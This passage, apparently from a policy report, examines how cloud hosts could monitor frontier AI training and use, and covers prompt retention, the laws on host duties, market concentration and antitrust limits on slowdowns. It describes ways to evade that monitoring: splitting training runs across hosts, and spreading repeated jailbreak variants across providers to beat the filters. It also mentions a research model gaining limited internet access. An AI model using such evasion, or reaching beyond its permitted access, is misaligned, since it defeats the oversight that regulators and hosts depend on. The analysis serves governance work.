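Only the last arrangement would let a customer keep using its model through a shutdown like the one in June. Europe would still depend on the United States, because the best accelerators are American designs and US export controls can apply to them abroad, as the November rule shows.

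A modest reserve is affordable, though, because a large open-weight model can run on a single $7.5 million Vera Rubin rack rather than a $40 billion data centre. A hospital system or tax office could keep essential work going on a few such racks, with a weaker model than the one it had lost access to.

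## What can a host see and stop, and can safety rules rely on it?

A host can see who rents its machines, how many accelerators each customer uses and for how long, and it can cut customers off. This is enough to estimate the size of a large training run. The host can see much less of what people do with a finished model, unless it also runs the service that handles their prompts. The main AI safety laws impose duties on developers, so most of what hosts do about safety depends on their contracts.

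### Four jobs for a host

A frontier lab may have reasons to leave things out when a regulator asks about its work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using hosts as intermediaries, as governments use banks to detect money laundering. Only a few hosts have enough accelerators to train a frontier model, and each usually serves several labs. Under the proposal, hosts would provide security, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules.

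As securers, hosts already guard their buildings, run firewalls and keep customers' data apart for commercial reasons, which helps stop anyone stealing a model's parameters. Heim and colleagues judged these measures good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly too weak against hackers backed by a government. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies and data-centre operators to manage security risks and report serious cyber incidents, but it sets no special standard for frontier models.

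Hosts keep basic records of who used how much compute and when, most of which they already collect for billing. A government could use these records to follow trends or to find out who built a system that has caused harm. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies adds to what hosts have to track.

As a verifier, a host checks what its customers tell it. If a lab reports that it trained several small models, the host could check that the lab hadn't used the chips to train one large model instead. This role is the least developed. Export controls require some identity checks, but no American or European safety law appears to make hosts compare a lab's reported training compute with their own records.

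Enforcers refuse, slow down or stop a customer's work. Hosts do this regularly under their own terms, and export controls can require them to refuse a customer. But a lab that skipped a safety test wouldn't automatically lose its compute, because no law requires the host to withhold it.

The United States began to build a fuller reporting scheme with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. Under the order, the Commerce Department also had to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have completed them, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

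### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must identify their customers and, when a customer is a company, its ultimate owners. A host could do the same before renting out enough accelerators to train a frontier model. If a firm founded two months ago asks for 20,000 accelerators, the host would want to know who is paying and whether the firm is acting for someone else. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky customers, and Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts may need to do so too.

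Such thorough checks are practical only because few customers rent on this scale. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer of American cloud companies, however small, and critics said it would harm privacy and competitiveness.

Customers who only use a model face lighter checks. Microsoft lets customers use most of the models it sells on Azure without registering. They must register to use a restricted model or to change the content filters or abuse monitoring.

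An identity check also can't show who is currently using an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. In such a case, the host would have the customer's correct name and a valid contract, but a criminal would be using the account.

### What the machines give away

The table shows what a host can learn when it rents out machines and the customer runs its own software on them.

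| What the host observes | What it suggests | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Number of chips and how they are connected | Whether a large training run is possible | Hardly |
| Hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Yes, but at a high cost |
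| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working together, and perhaps on what | Yes, but probably at a high cost |
| Activity counters on the chips | How much arithmetic the chips have done | Yes, but probably less efficiently |

Large training runs have a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data in regular bursts, with little traffic to the outside world. A service for users sends and receives text all day, and its load rises and falls with the users' working hours. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that hosts often already collect measurements of this activity to improve their services.

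Software can sort jobs by these patterns, though it makes mistakes. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. If a host checked 1,000 large jobs and 10 were training runs that customers should have reported, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. The host could reduce false alarms by asking customers to declare what they are running and investigating only when the measurements don't match. Real jobs would probably be harder to classify than those in the experiment, which used few types of hardware.

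The host normally can't read the code, the training data or the prompts, so it can't tell which safety tests a lab ran or whether a model was trained on dangerous biological data. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that might let a lab prove one such fact without revealing anything else. In 2024 this technique, called confidential computing, was still unproven for checking AI work on a commercial scale.

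### Estimating the size of a training run

A host can estimate a run's total computation from

operations = chips × maximum operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' maximum speed that the work achieves. Take 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34%. Each can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

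60,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

Heim and colleagues give this cluster as an example of what a customer would need to reach 10^26 operations. At these settings, about 38,000 chips would be enough. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $160 million, so very few customers come close to the threshold.

The host can read the number of chips and the time from the bill, but it has to measure or assume the other two figures. If it knows nothing about utilisation, it can say only that the run used at most 4.7 × 10^26 operations. If the lab used 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could do twice as many operations a second and the estimate doubles. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a frontier run from a small one, but not to show whether a lab is slightly above or below a legal limit.

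Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could power around 1.4 million H100s. Running together at 34% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in less than two and a half days.

### Why this says little about use

The same method is much less informative about inference. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^15 operations for a 10,000-token answer. An H100 could do that in two seconds at full speed. The amount of computing also doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a plan for a cyberattack takes no more than a holiday plan of the same length.

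A host that sees a million tokens' worth of work also can't tell whether 1,000 people received 1,000 tokens each or ten people received 100,000 each. The difference matters because a model can solve harder problems when it reasons for longer, and a limit on training compute doesn't account for that extra ability.

Training is also becoming harder for a host to recognise, because generating trial answers in reinforcement learning looks much like ordinary inference. A lab could honestly describe a cluster as running inference while using it to improve its next model.

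### Who reads the prompts?

Prompts and answers are much better evidence of misuse than power readings. Who can check them depends on how the customer gets the model.

The next table compares the standard terms for Anthropic's Fable models, OpenAI's models and self-hosted open-weight models. It draws on Anthropic's *Covered Models*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and the terms of Google Cloud and Microsoft, whose marketplace is called Foundry.

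| Route | Who screens requests | Records for safety monitoring | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable from Anthropic | Anthropic | All prompts and answers, 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS, alongside Anthropic's safety filters | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days, held by AWS | AWS |
| Fable on Google Cloud | Google, alongside Anthropic's safety filters | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days, held in Google's cloud | Google |
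| Fable on Foundry | Anthropic | All prompts and answers, 30 days | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Microsoft | Samples for human review after signs of abuse | Microsoft |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The customer, if anyone | Whatever the customer keeps | The owner of any rented machines |

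Labs may keep some records for much longer than a month. On its own consumer service, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven. Most other traffic is kept for only a month, so if a company discovers a fraud six weeks later and no filter flagged it at the time, the prompts will be gone.

Marketplaces that look alike can differ in who handles customers' prompts. AWS employees may review flagged Fable traffic on Bedrock, but AWS doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic. For Anthropic's models on Foundry, Microsoft provides the data centres, while Anthropic runs the inference and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged text can leave Azure for review by Anthropic's staff. For OpenAI's models on Foundry, Microsoft reviews the prompts itself and doesn't make them available to OpenAI.

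Google Cloud can share logs for certain advanced models with the labs that made them, to help customers meet their obligations to those labs. Under Anthropic's policy, stored Fable data stays in Google's cloud.

Hosts usually contact a customer before cutting it off. AWS sends questions by email and can suspend a customer that doesn't reply. Microsoft also notifies customers of suspected abuse and expects an answer. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review but warns that its detection may then be less accurate.

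A lab can also ask a host to withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic asked AWS to do with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, according to InfoQ (2026).

When a customer hosts an open-weight model itself, neither the developer nor the cloud company sees the prompts. A cloud company that learned of a crime could stop renting machines to the customer, but the customer could run the same model elsewhere. A customer with its own machines could keep running the model. Some open-weight models are screened less even in a marketplace, since AWS's retention rule for OpenAI's models exempts the gpt-oss models.

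These arrangements fit together worst when misuse needs to be reported. If someone used Fable on Bedrock to cause a disaster, California law would require Anthropic to report it, but AWS would hold the prompts. AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse images to the authorities, but its guide to abuse detection describes no similar channel for telling labs or regulators about cyberattacks or weapons research.

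### The dispute over Fable's data

Before Fable, many business customers had zero data retention, meaning that neither the lab nor the host stored their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic ended this for Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026, however customers access the models. Bedrock now blocks a request if the model requires data storage but the account is set to store nothing, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

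Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One method is to send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filters, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A system that deletes each request immediately can't link them.

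Customers in banking, medicine and law often have strict rules about who may hold their data. Microsoft restricted access to Fable 5 over the policy, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. Unpopular models and stronger competition also contributed, so nobody can say how much revenue the policy cost.

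Anthropic then offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read it. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

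While Anthropic phases in the new system, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention. On Bedrock, this exception runs until the end of 2026. Anthropic's filters still check each request as it arrives, but without stored text they can't search for patterns that develop over days.

The compromise should work well when a bank wants to catch a thief who has stolen an employee's password. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the warning goes to the people who caused it. Choosing eligible customers carefully can reduce that risk. Attacks spread across several companies will also be harder to recognise if each company holds its own records.

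Competition makes strict monitoring hard to sustain. A lab that insists on keeping data can lose customers to one that doesn't, and a host that reads prompts can lose customers to one that promises not to. A legal minimum level of monitoring for the most capable models would reduce that pressure.

### Do safety laws put duties on hosts?

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that develop them and put them on the market. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A lab that rents its machines has to pass that last duty on to its host by contract. Renting out accelerators doesn't by itself bring a cloud company under these rules, but the company has the same duties for its own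 models and might count as a distributor of some AI systems it sells.

California's SB 53 also applies to developers, specifically those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, which would not include an ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

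An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers capable of training a covered model, keep records and be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 left those duties out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't place a similar requirement on hosts.

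Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three proposals in the US Congress, and the duties it describes are also mainly for developers. The proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A regulator enforcing such a limit would have good reason to ask for hosts' records, because a lab could otherwise hide a training run.

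It makes sense to put the main duty on developers, who know their models best and can change them. But the laws leave regulators dependent on what developers report, even though hosts often have independent evidence. Requiring hosts to confirm the size of the largest training runs would fill part of that gap. The laws could also require hosts that store prompts to report evidence of catastrophic misuse to the developer or the regulator.

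### Privacy and cost

Recording how many chips a lab uses, and for how long, is less intrusive than reading prompts, but the records can still show when the lab is about to finish a new model. A host with its own AI lab would have to keep these records from its model teams.

Governments could misuse the records too. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. One possible answer is for an American host to report on a French customer to the French government, which would decide what to pass on.

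Checks should cost the labs relatively little. Even $1 million of checks would add less than 1% to the cost of a $160 million training run. Compliance could be harder for small hosts to absorb. A department that costs $5 million a year is trivial for Amazon but would take 5% of the revenue of a neocloud that brings in $100 million a year. Rules that apply only to hosts with enough connected accelerators for a frontier training run would exempt most small hosts.

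### Splitting the work

A lab could avoid a reporting limit by dividing a training run among several hosts. If it split the earlier run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations equally between two hosts, each would see 0.8 × 10^26, which is below the limit of 10^26.

If the lab uses all 60,000 chips at one host for 45 days and then moves to the other, each host can still see that the lab is doing about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, fast enough to pass the limit within 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate as well as the total. But if the lab rents 30,000 chips from each host at the same time, both the rate and the total at each host look too low, and only comparing the two hosts' records would reveal the run.

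Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the limit is just above today's models, a lab would have to split the next one among more than ten hosts to stay below it. Few hosts have enough capacity, and training across so many would be slow and difficult. This is a good answer for the largest runs, but it doesn't work for a run only slightly above the limit, and better training methods keep making runs of that size more capable.

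Splitting requests across companies is much easier when the aim is to misuse a finished model. The attacker with 300 variations could send 100 each through Anthropic, Bedrock and Google Cloud, under three different names. All the requests would go to the same model, but no single company would hold all of them.

Legitimate labs also divide their work among hosts. Anthropic rents from at least six companies for ordinary commercial reasons, so no single host knows how much compute Anthropic uses in total. A regulator would need reports from all of them, in a common format that prevents double counting.

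### Labs that run their own data centres

Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, so no independent host can check what it says about that training. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, but they recognise that a company acting as both developer and host has little reason to report itself. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and a register of advanced chips. An inspector who knew how many accelerators Google had bought could at least ask what each large cluster was used for.

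Close partnerships raise a similar difficulty. Amazon could be too slow to report a problem at Anthropic because it owns shares in the company, or too eager because the two compete.

The Fable shutdown shows how hard it is to tell a host's safety concerns from its commercial interests. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers found they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the export-control order followed. Some reports suggest they told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, as a responsible host should be, but it also sells competing models. A regulator with its own testers could have checked the finding without relying on either company.

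## Does having few hosts make frontier AI safer?

Having few hosts makes it easier to protect models from theft and to check large training runs. But it also makes failures larger and makes regulators depend on the hosts to police use that the hosts profit from. Independent inspection would probably improve safety more than changing the number of hosts.

### What gets easier with few hosts

Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a regulator who wants to know how much compute labs use can get most of the answer from them. If hundreds of companies shared that compute, inspectors would have to deal with far more owners and could more easily miss an unreported training run.

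Hackers also have fewer places from which to steal a model's parameters when few companies host it. Suppose each company that holds a copy has a 2% chance of losing it to hackers in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of a theft that year is then 2% with one host and 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5) with five, because hackers need to succeed only once. The real increase may be larger, since hackers can pick the host with the weakest security.

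Adding a host makes a lab's service more reliable, because several hosts rarely fail at once, but it also makes the lab's model easier to steal.

Large hosts can afford better security. A security programme that costs $100 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a host with $10 billion of sales and 20% at one with $500 million. But a large host may not buy strong security, and a host that holds several labs' models is a more attractive target.

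Coordination is also easier in a small group, although this is more an argument for few labs than for few hosts. If a slowdown works only when every lab keeps to it, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, it succeeds 81% of the time with four labs and 36% of the time with twenty. Hosts could help by confirming that no customer is secretly running a large training job.

The EU's antitrust chief says competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. For example, competition could give customers another company to switch to after a safety failure.

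### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email for almost a day. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on 14 November. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reported disruption at businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries.

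The cause was a defect in the Windows software on Microsoft's gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update. The company's load tests missed it because they used machines with fewer processor cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

Three ordinary events then exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the company's servers could normally have handled all three at once.

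During a Microsoft 365 outage, the system sent traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones, which then froze too. More than 80% of the servers had stopped responding within two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Each remaining server would then have needed to carry more than five times its usual share. The barriers between regions failed to contain the problem, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as engineers restarted them.

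The outage also affected AI services. Microsoft lists its Copilot assistant among them, and *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Claude had problems with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which link the models to a customer's email and files.

However, there is little sign that the models themselves stopped running. On Downdetector, a website where users report faults, reports peaked at about 130,000 for Outlook and 6,000 for Copilot, but only 875 for Azure, according to *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (Millward, 2026). AWS, which had no part in Microsoft's failure, had more reports than Azure, at roughly 1,000.

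The outage is therefore good evidence that one company's software can fail across the world at once, but weak evidence about failures in AI hosting. A host that installs the same serving software in every region runs a similar risk, because automatic transfers can spread a fault as well as contain it.

During the outage, Microsoft's security services kept working, but customers also couldn't see the alerts in the portal, according to a security executive quoted by Kitson (2026) in *Microsoft 365 services remain offline in global outage*. If a company runs AI agents and their monitoring on the same host, a similar fault could hide the warnings while the agents keep working.

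A second supplier helps if the customer has arranged it in advance. One Microsoft reseller told Millward that another company's backup email service had helped during the outage.

### Power over users and regulators

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that a company with enough market power can govern people privately, through contracts and technical decisions they can't negotiate. He thinks people's rights are most at risk when they need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions and can't effectively challenge those decisions.

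Belo, the Argentine company that Anthropic suspended by mistake, met most of these conditions. But it could switch to another lab's model, which would have been impossible if there had been only one supplier.

A government can also use a small group of hosts to control everyone who depends on them. It could stop a dangerous training run with a few orders. It could also punish a lab for criticising it, as the US government tried to do to Anthropic through its military contractors. Having few hosts makes both easier, so protection against abuse has to come from courts and clear limits on what governments can order.

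Regulators and researchers often depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Marciniak points out that universities without large amounts of compute can't reproduce or challenge many claims about frontier models. Free cloud credits help, but they may also steer research towards topics that suit the provider. His article reviews varied cases and doesn't measure how often this happens. Governments can depend on these companies too. For example, the US government reportedly acted on Amazon's finding when it restricted Fable.

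Hosts also earn money from customers they may need to suspend. At the rates in the earlier example of a lab like Anthropic, a customer who spends $1 million a month on Claude through a marketplace brings the host about $200,000 a month in profit, with $160,000 from the fee and $40,000 from the compute. The host loses that money if it suspends the customer, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. A scandal or lawsuit could cost the host much more, which gives it some reason to act, especially in obvious cases.

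### Do computing bills press labs to take risks?

Minimum compute payments make it more expensive for a lab to delay a new model, because the lab owes them whether or not it releases the model. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month and use $300 million of compute. If the lab pays only for the compute it uses, a month's delay costs it $700 million. If it has already committed to paying for that compute, the delay costs the full $1 billion, unless it can use the machines for something else.

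When compute is scarce, a lab that delays a model can usually use its machines to serve more customers with an older model or do more research. The pressure to release should be strongest when compute is plentiful and the lab has large bills and idle machines. Anthropic could face that situation if demand weakens after its payments rise in 2027. Google can also defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so delaying a model could cost Anthropic investment as well as sales.

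Safeguards can reduce revenue too. A filter that wrongly blocked requests worth 1% of Anthropic's sales would cost it about $680 million a year at the third-quarter rate. Lower compute bills would offset little of that loss if Anthropic had already committed to paying for the capacity.

There is only indirect evidence that compute bills affect safety decisions. In the closest case, Anthropic relaxed its storage rule for Fable prompts after business customers objected. Commercial pressure plainly influenced that safeguard. Fixed compute bills may have made those customers more valuable, but a company without such bills would also have wanted to keep them.

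The evidence of pressure from competitors is stronger. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that the pace of progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

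Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October went further and accused it of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. The dispute is about the company's priorities in general, so it isn't direct evidence about compute bills either.

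OpenAI's pauses show that high costs don't always prevent a lab from pausing training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

If OpenAI was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, half of it on research, leaving all the research machines idle for those 11 days would have cost about $600 million. The real cost was probably lower, because the machines could do other work. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, especially if other labs kept training.

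### Why the labs asked for an antitrust exemption

If AI labs slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others, but competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to compete less. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the ways an agreement harms competition against the ways it helps it. Labs that shared a test for biological risks would probably be within the law. Labs that agreed to withhold better models for six months would have much more trouble defending the agreement, because their customers would lose improvements that competition would have brought.

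Safety is a weak defence under this rule. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an American engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Antitrust law doesn't let companies justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield the companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also doubted that the companies were sincere in seeking more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request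 "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because labs could profit from an agreement to do less research. If all the leading labs halved their spending on research compute, Anthropic could eventually save about a fifth of its revenue without falling behind them.

But a slowdown would also let developers outside the agreement catch up, including Chinese labs and makers of open-weight models. Since the leaders earn most from their newest models, an agreement among them alone could weaken their competitive advantage. It would protect them better if the government also held back the developers behind them, for example by requiring tests that small companies couldn't afford.

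Critics make a similar complaint about the rules that Amodei wants. In June he proposed mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture and compares it to drug companies designing approval rules that keep cheaper generic drugs off the market. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

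The cost of testing could favour large labs. A $20 million test would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would cost a company with $100 million in annual revenue 20%. Governments could avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier, or by paying for their tests.

### Guidance or an exemption?

Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrower antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill earlier that year. The legal risk became more concrete in September, when a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that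 the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own contributors, so their answers aren't a survey of the profession.

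Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. But a letter doesn't stop customers from suing. It may be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, while labs would probably want an antitrust exemption before agreeing to delay their models.

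A narrow exemption could allow a delay only after an independent body found a specific danger. It could expire after a few months, require a government observer at meetings and ban discussion of prices or customers. It would still need inspectors, because a lab that secretly kept training would gain an advantage over those that stopped.

### Public compute and independent inspection

The table compares four ways to improve safety without relying on a small group of companies to police themselves.

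| Design | Benefit for safety | Effect on competition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Researchers can test models without a host's favour | Gives small developers another supplier | Very expensive at frontier scale |
| Independent inspection | Someone checks what labs and hosts report | Small, if the rules spare small firms | Inspectors need rare skills and wide access |
| Antitrust guidance | Labs can share safety work with less legal risk | Small | Doesn't prevent private lawsuits |
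| Narrow exemption | Labs can slow down together in an emergency | Could shelter a cartel | Doesn't bind developers outside the agreement |

Marciniak wants public research capacity so that universities can examine AI systems without depending on the companies that make them. A useful amount is affordable. At Bernstein's prices, ten Vera Rubin racks with 720 GPUs would cost about $111 million, including their share of the data centre, and could run and test the largest open-weight models. A public laboratory that competes at the frontier would cost far more, since matching OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $75 billion.

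Public machines also don't give researchers access to closed models. A lab would have to either give them a copy, which creates another place the model could be stolen from, or let them test it on the machines of the lab's own host. For closed models, a legal right to inspect may therefore help researchers more than extra chips.

Inspectors would be more independent if their budget didn't depend on fees they negotiated with individual companies. A levy of 0.1% on the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 would raise up to $740 million. That would pay for the small public cluster and hundreds of well-paid specialists, who could compare labs' reports with hosts' records and run their own tests on models.

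Of the four designs, inspection has the strongest case because it is useful whether there are three hosts or thirty. It reduces regulators' dependence on the hosts when there are few, and sets a minimum standard of security when there are many, so that thieves can't simply pick a careless one. Public compute would make inspectors harder to mislead, and an exemption would be much less dangerous if inspectors could verify what the labs had agreed to do.
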